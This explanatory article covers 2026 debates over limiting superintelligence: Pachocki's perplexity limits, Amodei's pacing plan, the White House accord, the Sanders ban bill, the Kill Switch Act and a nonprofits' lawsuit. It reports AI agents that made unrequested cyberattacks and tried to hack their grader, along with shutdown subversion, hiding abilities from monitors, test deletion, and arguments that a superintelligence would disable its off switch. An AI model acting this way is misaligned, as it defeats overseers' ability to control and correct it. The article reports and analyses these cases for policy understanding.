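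Wang then said that society should not accept a handover to AI, and that the industry should build technology that gives all people more agency. He strongly believed this was possible, though he thought it would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

Wang announces that superintelligence is arriving and then criticizes people for calling it inevitable, which seems odd. He may mean that people could still decide not to build it, or that it will come but people can decide what role it has. His words about lazy thinking fit either reading, but the essay's title, his job, and his stated aim of building technology that empowers people suggest the second.

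On that reading, the alarming and hopeful parts of the essay fit together. If AI companies were still stuck on hard technical problems, their intentions would matter less, because they could not build superintelligence whatever they decided. Wang thinks those problems are probably solved, so the outcome now depends mainly on human decisions. This also helps explain why he puts so much weight on the coming year, since companies can limit automated research more easily before they depend on it. However, he names no event or deadline that would make that year the critical one.

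The hopeful part of Wang's case is much vaguer than the warning. Wang does not say what the "meaningfully different actions" would be, and Kanchwala points out that he does not say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path. Wang is also not alone in opposing a handover. Axios reported on 25 November that executives at several companies were pushing back against the idea that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI, a view it described as common inside Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to that account of his views, and Mowshowitz found the objection consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

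Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argued that opposing a handover is not a plan. Once superintelligence exists, he thinks, people will face strong pressure to hand over decisions, and the known alternatives look even worse. The only acceptable way he sees to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence. He made the same complaint about a more detailed proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use AI to monitor other AI and to keep well-aligned systems ahead of badly aligned ones. That would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one. The same objection could be made to Wang's essay, because Wang wants people to stay in charge of systems he finds it hard to imagine them controlling.

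### Wang's reply to Jon Favreau

Wang was more specific in his reply to Jon Favreau, the former Obama speechwriter, who had asked for politicians to act. He wrote that his warning was not unique, that "this path is not inevitable", and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He said he was proud of the safety work he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had done, and that Meta was investing more in safety every day. His examples were decisions by his own company rather than by politicians.

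One was Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse model for months, which Lichtenberg reported. The delay shows that Meta will sometimes hold back a product while its competitors continue. But Meta's own researchers can use a model before its public launch. If a model began to improve its successors, it would probably do so inside the company, where a delayed launch would not stop it. A delay protects more against criminal misuse than against either of the dangers in Wang's essay.

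His other example bears more directly on self-improvement. Zuckerberg had called on all AI laboratories, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority of compute" (computing power) to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. The proposal would limit self-improvement by leaving fewer chips for it, since models that design their successors need chips to test their ideas.

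How much the promise would slow the loop depends on details that Wang did not give. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 90% of them to serve customers, leaving 100,000 for research. If it doubles its chips the next year and keeps the same share, it will have 200,000 for research, so its research can grow quickly while it keeps the promise. Such growth is realistic, since Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion between January and October. A limit on the amount of computing power used for research would be firmer than a limit on the share.

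Somebody would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. An engineer who uses a coding model to speed up Meta's servers is serving customers, but the same improvement may make the next training run cheaper. If each laboratory classified its own work, it could label such projects as customer service and claim to have kept the promise.

### Zuckerberg's August essay

Zuckerberg set out Meta's course in an essay three months before the proof. It appeared on 10 August and ran to more than 6,500 words, according to Daly in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Daly uses AI every day but found the essay hard to accept and called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

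Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. He thinks its main purpose should be invention rather than automation, and that everyone should have it. In his view, great advances rarely come from established institutions alone. He alludes to the Wright brothers, who worked in a bicycle shop and believed that people could fly, and to Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. If a few institutions controlled superintelligence, people like them might never get to use it.

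Wang therefore calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety, and argues that hoping for an absolute power to look after humanity has not historically led to good outcomes. In his view, nobody could resist a company that alone had superintelligence, but if everybody had it, a person who tried to use it against others would face millions of people with equally powerful tools.

Zuckerberg was surprised to find the talk of many AI developers so "filled with doom". He could not understand why people who believed AI would eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it. He also thought it a mistake to conclude that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He has since rejected Amodei's call for a global slowdown, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported. The essay also has an obvious commercial side. Platformer,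 a technology newsletter, observed that the essay's policy proposals closely match Meta's interests.

Wang and Zuckerberg both expect superintelligence soon, want it to increase what ordinary people can do, and reject fatalism. Wang's call for "greater agency and empowerment" would fit in Zuckerberg's essay, and Wang's reply to Favreau presents Zuckerberg's call on computing power as part of the answer.

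Zuckerberg worries mainly about some people having too much power over others, and he wants to spread superintelligence widely to prevent that. Wang worries that people will lose power to the AI itself. Three months after Zuckerberg complained about talk of doom, Wang, his head of AI, published one of the most widely read examples of it. Zuckerberg's question was about jobs and human relevance, but it also applies to Wang, who finds it hard to imagine controlling a vastly superior system and runs a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name.

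Zuckerberg's plan has a weakness even if the AI always obeys. Sola notes that a machine can outperform people and still depend on whoever owns its servers, data and distribution channels. If billions of people used a superintelligence that ran in Meta's data centers, Meta could still change what it did or switch it off. To balance power between people and companies, users would need some control over the systems, for example by running them on their own computers. That would also make a dangerous system much harder to recall.

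If Wang is right about control, the weakness is more serious, because a balance of power between people requires that each person's AI do what that person wants. Suppose somebody uses AI to attack a city's water supply, and the residents ask their own systems to defend it. The plan works if those systems obey. If nobody can direct a system that far exceeds human ability, giving one to everybody would leave the residents with millions of systems they could not control.

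## The proposal that AI laboratories agree on limits

Wang asked the AI industry to leave its default path but did not say what it should do instead. On the same Sunday, 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the companies training the most capable models agree on limits and stay within them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI (Pachocki, 2026). Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

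The Korea Daily (2026), in *Riemann Hypothesis — Silicon Valley Sounds Alarms Over AI Superintelligence*, presented Pachocki's post and Wang's essay together as alarms that followed the Riemann proof. Pachocki says he published because shared safety measures are urgent, and the mathematical results that the newspaper reports from his post come from OpenAI's own models. He also wrote that releasing internal measurements "took some consideration", because competitors would learn where OpenAI stands. This suggests he had been planning the post for longer than the two days since the proof.

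Pachocki had explained the underlying worry in "An Alien Mind", an essay from early September. According to Parekh, he described AI models as grown rather than designed. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model one at a time, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot fully describe how the whole model works. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the researchers. OpenAI has no theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, and Pachocki does not expect one soon.

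He also distinguished goal alignment, which means that a model tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which means that it holds principles that still guide it when instructions are unclear or conflict. For example, a model told to cut a hospital's costs might sincerely try to comply by canceling the night shift, but a model with sound values would see that nobody wanted this.

Pachocki, Amodei and Coxon were among more than 1,000 researchers who signed a statement asking governments to coordinate a brake for self-improving models. Pachocki proposed a way to decide when to use one in a November post.

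### What log-perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Log-perplexity is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. To calculate it for a text of N tokens, researchers look up the probability p that the model gave to each correct token and average the negative natural logarithms:

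log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ N

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In this example, each word is one token, and the model, having read "I", gives "really" a probability of 10%. It then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, which average about 1.54. A lower loss is better, and a model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of 0.

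The formula uses natural logarithms, so OpenAI's figures are in nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Pachocki thinks this number tracks intelligence because prediction is equivalent to compression. A program that compresses files gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, so a better predictor produces smaller files. Working out what a computer program is for helps to predict its next line well. In his view, the other techniques laboratories use mostly make use of intelligence that comes from the simple process of prediction.

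### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found a sharp change in February 2026, after which log-perplexity fell about seven times as fast.

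| Period | Fall per year, in nats per token | Time to fall by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 11 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 7 weeks |

The last column matters because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the range between about 0.70 and 0.68, a span of 0.02. At the recent pace, OpenAI would cross that range in less time than a government usually takes to hold a consultation.

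A change of 0.02 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 49.7% to 50.7%, but this gain applies to every token, so it compounds over a long text. For a file of 1,000 tokens, the probability the model assigns to the whole file becomes about 485 million times as high.

Even so, nobody can tell from log-perplexity which abilities a model has. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that current tests may not cover them. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit based on log-perplexity could still be a sensible precaution, but it would have to be set without knowing at what level dangerous capabilities appear.

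The figures may have faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a 2024 change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Such an omission could distort comparisons between the oldest models and later ones, but it would not explain a turn in the graph in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement, partly because recent models have trained more heavily on code, which is what OpenAI tested. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

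### The rule that Pachocki proposes

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to attack one another's safety cases, before anyone first uses such models. A safety case is a company's argument that a model is safe enough to use. He also wants laboratories to commit to a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

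His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to work less well on more capable models, so the limit would give researchers time to replace them. After the first milestone, the laboratories would set a second limit with its own milestone, and so on.

Pachocki's rule has an advantage over a pause of fixed length because it ties the limit to an achievement. If laboratories agreed to stop for six months, they could resume having learned nothing. Under his rule they could not continue until somebody had built the new monitor, so every laboratory near the limit would have a commercial reason to pay for that research.

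The same incentive could lead them to accept a poor monitor. A company with a finished model held back by the limit would want to believe that the milestone had been reached, and so would its competitors. Pachocki's request for a concrete milestone helps, but "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is not yet concrete enough to test. The laboratories would have to specify, for example, what share of planted misconduct a monitor must catch, and on which models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who favors other ways of slowing AI, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

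Pachocki uses 0.70 and 0.68 to mark where he expects new abilities, and the passage that proposes the first limit does not set it at either number. After the post appeared, several of his colleagues said that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal, which leaves the number, the milestone and the means of enforcement to be negotiated later.

### The objection about tokens

Laboratories divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same log-perplexity can mean different things at different companies. Manheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* on the day of Pachocki's post. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is a smaller piece of text and easier to predict, which lowers the log-perplexity.

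For instance, two models that predict the same text equally well might each have a total loss of 175 nats on it. If one splits the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 175 ÷ 250, or 0.70. If the other splits it into 350 tokens, its log-perplexity is 175 ÷ 350, or 0.50. Under a common limit of 0.68, the first model's company could continue, while the second's would already have passed the limit.

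A per-token limit would also be easy to evade. The second company could retrain its model with longer tokens, so that the same text took only 200 tokens. If the model's total loss stayed the same, its loss per token would be 0.875, and it would appear far from the limit even though it was no weaker.

Measuring the loss per byte fixes this, because the number of bytes in a text stays the same however a model divides it. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a letter of English usually takes one. If the text in the example is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 0.175 nats per byte. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard. Manheim accepted that Pachocki's wording allows the adjustment, but complained that a good-faith proposal would not leave rivals to explain why the rule needed correcting.

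Laboratories that count bytes would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which other laboratories cannot use and which may suit models trained on similar code. A common limit would need a common text that no model had seen. Companies would have to keep that text out of their training data, and somebody would have to check that they did. An independent body could hold the text and run the test, but each company would then have to let outsiders test its unreleased models.

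A laboratory could also make its score worse on purpose. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily find a less obvious trick that raises perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to manipulate, but agreed that a laboratory could easily sabotage its score on a known text.

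Even an unmanipulated perplexity score can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically when this happens. Perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For example, a cautious model might give the correct token a probability of 60% on eight occasions out of ten, and on the other two prefer a wrong token and give the correct one 30%. Its log-perplexity is 0.65. A bolder model that gives the correct token 99% on nine occasions but only 0.1% on the tenth is right more often, yet gets a worse score of 0.70. A limit between the two scores would stop the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one.

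### What the limit would leave out

Log-perplexity measures a model at the end of pretraining. Laboratories then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems, and let it reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure misses what models gain from this reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters.

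OpenAI's figures support him. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, but Mowshowitz found little difference between their scores. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. December 2024, Wang's date for the change in AI's abilities, falls within the same period. If laboratories had adopted a limit in 2023 just below GPT-4's score, they could have made most of that progress without breaking it.

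Since then, pretraining has become important again. Mowshowitz sees steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onward, a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another gap between GPT-6.2 and a model OpenAI has not released. A limit on pretraining would therefore be more restrictive in 2026 than it would have been in 2024.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much of the progress in reasoning models would have continued if pretraining had not improved. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained models they were built on, correcting for differences in how they split text into tokens. He compared the results with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same log-perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year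 for the best open models overall. By this estimate, about 52% of the progress would have continued, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

On that estimate, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because laboratories that could no longer improve pretraining would move their researchers and chips to the later stages. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. He also thinks half speed would be better than nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing. His test weakens two of the technical objections, since he corrected for tokens and his main result was nearly the same for code, web pages and other text.

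Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power, because a cap on finished models lets a laboratory keep discovering better training methods, which it could use all at once if the agreement collapsed. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, saw an advantage in limiting log-perplexity. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a log-perplexity limit would cover those gains, at least in pretraining, while a cap on chips would not. An agreement could include both limits, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for that.

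### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress ten weeks before Pachocki's post. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

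Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and in November he wrote that the evaluators had started work.

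He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he believes that even a year or two of extra research could greatly reduce the risk.

Pachocki cites Amodei's essay, and both want companies to coordinate, but Pachocki would limit how capable AI can become, while Amodei would limit how fast it improves. Under Pachocki's rule, a laboratory could race to the limit but would then have to wait, possibly for years, until somebody reached the milestone. Amodei's plan would slow each advance without requiring a halt.

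This could become a real disagreement if the milestone were late, because Pachocki's limit would then turn into a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. The essay also outlines legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. However, a speed limit alone does not guarantee that safety research will be finished by the time a dangerous ability arrives.

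The proposals would also complement each other in one respect, because Pachocki's limit depends on numbers that each company measures privately, and Amodei's evaluators could check them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition pushes companies to take risks but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. Analysts cited by The Korea Daily were also suspicious of OpenAI, which they thought wanted to shape future rules and hold Anthropic in check. An uncorrected per-token limit would indeed have made Anthropic look closer to exceeding it. But both companies have also accepted disadvantages. OpenAI gave its rivals useful information, and Anthropic let outsiders watch its work. The companies'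 self-interest is a good reason to have somebody else write and enforce the rule, but it does little to justify rejecting a limit altogether.

### The antitrust problem

Such agreements are risky under American law because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the largest car makers agreed not to sell a faster engine for two years, buyers would lose the benefit of competition between them. An agreement among AI laboratories not to train a better model looks much the same, even if its purpose is safety.

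Amodei wrote in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the essay. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

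The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. Under Pachocki's proposal, a future plaintiff would not have this problem, because a joint commitment not to cross a limit is itself an agreement. The companies would then have to argue that the agreement was reasonable, and concern for safety might not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

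Some forms of cooperation don't carry this risk. Competitors often develop technical standards together, and agreeing on how to measure loss per byte would not restrict anyone's products. Publishing separate figures, as OpenAI did, requires no agreement at all. The risk grows when companies promise one another to hold back a model or stop a training run, which is the part of the plan that would slow AI.

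Regulators could publish guidance on which discussions between companies the government would not challenge. That guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who filed the September suit. To protect a common limit from such suits, Congress would probably have to pass an exemption or set the limit itself.

### What the companies have agreed

The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei and Zuckerberg signed in person, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI.

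Under the accord, companies that train or deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor. A committee of the board should oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

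None of these four controls limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

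Altman has suggested using the accord's commitment to common standards as the basis for discussing perplexity. That would require other companies to share their figures. On 30 November Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He noted that Anthropic prefers to test what models can do but had not named a specific measure to use instead. He quoted Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that an unredacted METR report on Anthropic already contains the equivalent numbers but has no inside information. Mowshowitz would accept figures that outsiders cannot yet compare between companies, because each company's figures over time would show whether its progress was speeding up.

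## The case for stopping superintelligence by law

The White House accord leaves AI companies to police themselves. Several people who replied to Wang on 22 November wanted politicians to police them instead, arguing that a company that expects to lose control of its product should not decide whether to build it.

The replies crossed party lines. They came from Jon Favreau, Obama's former speechwriter, and from Megyn Kelly, who backed Trump in 2024 and called for an "all-hands-on-deck reaction", as Giella reported. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who once ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, wrote that AI will take over many fields if people follow the path of least resistance, and that the time to change course is now. Representative Yassamin Ansari was the most specific, calling for Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.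 Only Ansari asked for a ban in the remarks Giella quoted, and the others' alarm doesn't necessarily mean they would support one.

### Why supporters do not trust the companies to stop

Supporters of a ban start with what AI developers believe. Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before he resigned on 8 September. The Washington Times (2026) reported his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said executives admit to fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic had, but he called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its internal chat. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, said that staff at many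 AI developers desperately want to slow down, and that senior people are generally the most worried.

This is good evidence of what insiders think, but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimated 10% to 20% and called all such numbers wild guesses. Axios also noted that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

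Supporters don't need to know the exact chance of extinction to make their case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asks how governments should respond if that chance is "only" 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 800 million people.

Supporters say the response should not be left to the companies because they compete with one another. If one laboratory stopped for a year, it could lose customers to a rival and face objections from investors, and the danger would remain because the rival would still be building. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists the companies' earlier promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt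 further development", if their systems outgrew their ability to run them safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the senator's office, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The pause shows that a leading company can stop, but it came after a state had gone to court, so it hardly shows that companies will stop without legal pressure.

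The last part of the case is that nobody could undo the mistake. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not level off at human ability, and that a system that can carry out long, difficult projects will behave as if it had goals. Developers cannot choose those goals precisely, because they train a model rather than write its goals line by line. Almost any goal would give the system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since it could achieve little without power or after a shutdown.

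Engineers usually learn from disasters. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed cabins. If a superintelligence took control, nobody would be able to correct its design. Bensinger and colleagues therefore want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt the most advanced AI projects everywhere.

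The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that a superintelligence's goals would very likely be wrong. A weaker claim would still support a halt. If developers could not tell whether the goals were right and had only one chance to find out, they would have good reason to wait.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled their bill on 23 September.

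It would permanently forbid any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

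The bill's weakest point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

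Under this definition, a system only has to equal people, not far exceed them, and the summary does not specify which people. A model that writes software, drafts contracts and translates as well as a typical professional might already qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The September announcement supports this objection, because it includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban and also states that AI systems are already escaping human control.

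Sanders and Casar partly answer this in their summary, where they say the agency would have such abilities removed, with advice from a board of experts. Supporters could also defend a low threshold by arguing that a law that applied only once a system was far beyond human ability might come too late to stop it. That would be a reasonable case for banning human-level AI, but the sponsors would have to make it openly.

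Lawmakers could avoid some of the difficulty by defining advanced systems by the computing power used to train them. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, treats a system as advanced if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes legislation. A company can calculate how many operations it will use before it starts training. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so the threshold would need regular revision. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition for Congress to approve.

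Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban had little chance of passing the Republican Congress in September. Several employees of leading AI companies supported it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the new members do not take their seats until January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them. If Trump vetoed the ban, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

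### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would not stop anybody from building a more capable model.

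The bill applies to models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company would have to sell or offer such a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce the rules, and could order a shutdown or a milder step after any of these incidents outside testing:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
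- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Read literally, the last item is broad enough to cover a coding model that deletes failing tests, though nobody would shut down a national service over that. The bill deals with this by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident.

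A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Over a year that comes to $7.3 billion, or about 5% of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, so a determined company could afford it for a while. The government could also take the company to court.

The bill has two gaps that matter for loss of control. First, it covers only companies that offer a model to outsiders, so a laboratory could apparently keep a model for its own research without building a switch for it. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin in that kind of internal research. Second, a switch works only on computers that the company controls, so it would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere or a model whose files the public had already downloaded.

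Lieu cites an episode from June to answer people who think the government already has enough power. The Commerce Department issued an export-control order, and Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline around the world. Lieu argued that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and a global shutdown. The bill must first get through committee, but in August he wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

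The Kill Switch Act would work only if people could still stop the system, and supporters of a ban fear that they could not. A switch is useful against today's misbehaving agents, but if Bensinger and colleagues are right, it would offer little protection against a superintelligence, which would have strong reason to disable the switch before anyone used it.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November rather than wait for Congress. The groups were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

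The nonprofits want two orders from the judge, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than the best system each had on the day of the filing. The other would forbid them to let AI conduct or direct research into more capable systems on its own. An engineer could presumably still use AI to write code for an experiment, but the company could not let the AI choose and run the experiments.

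The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property through unlawful or unfair business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy, so the case may well survive an early challenge on this point.

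It will be harder to show that building a better model is unlawful. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls illegal, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because unauthorized access to a computer is already a crime. But a judge who accepted it could order the companies to prevent hacking without freezing all progress. To justify a freeze, the groups also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger a whole community.

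Much of their evidence is the executives' own words. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Altman's remark is 11 years old, and Amodei's estimate, as The Washington Times described it, includes severe job losses and misuse as well as loss of control. The quotations make the companies look reckless, but the court will probably want evidence about particular systems.

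By 13 November, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. If the groups won, the court could hold a company in contempt for disobeying its orders, but the orders would bind only the companies the groups had sued, so a laboratory in China could continue its work.

### The China objection

Opponents of strict limits often argue that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. In his interview with Cappelletti, Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev during the Cold War, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI. His bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to keep other countries from building it.

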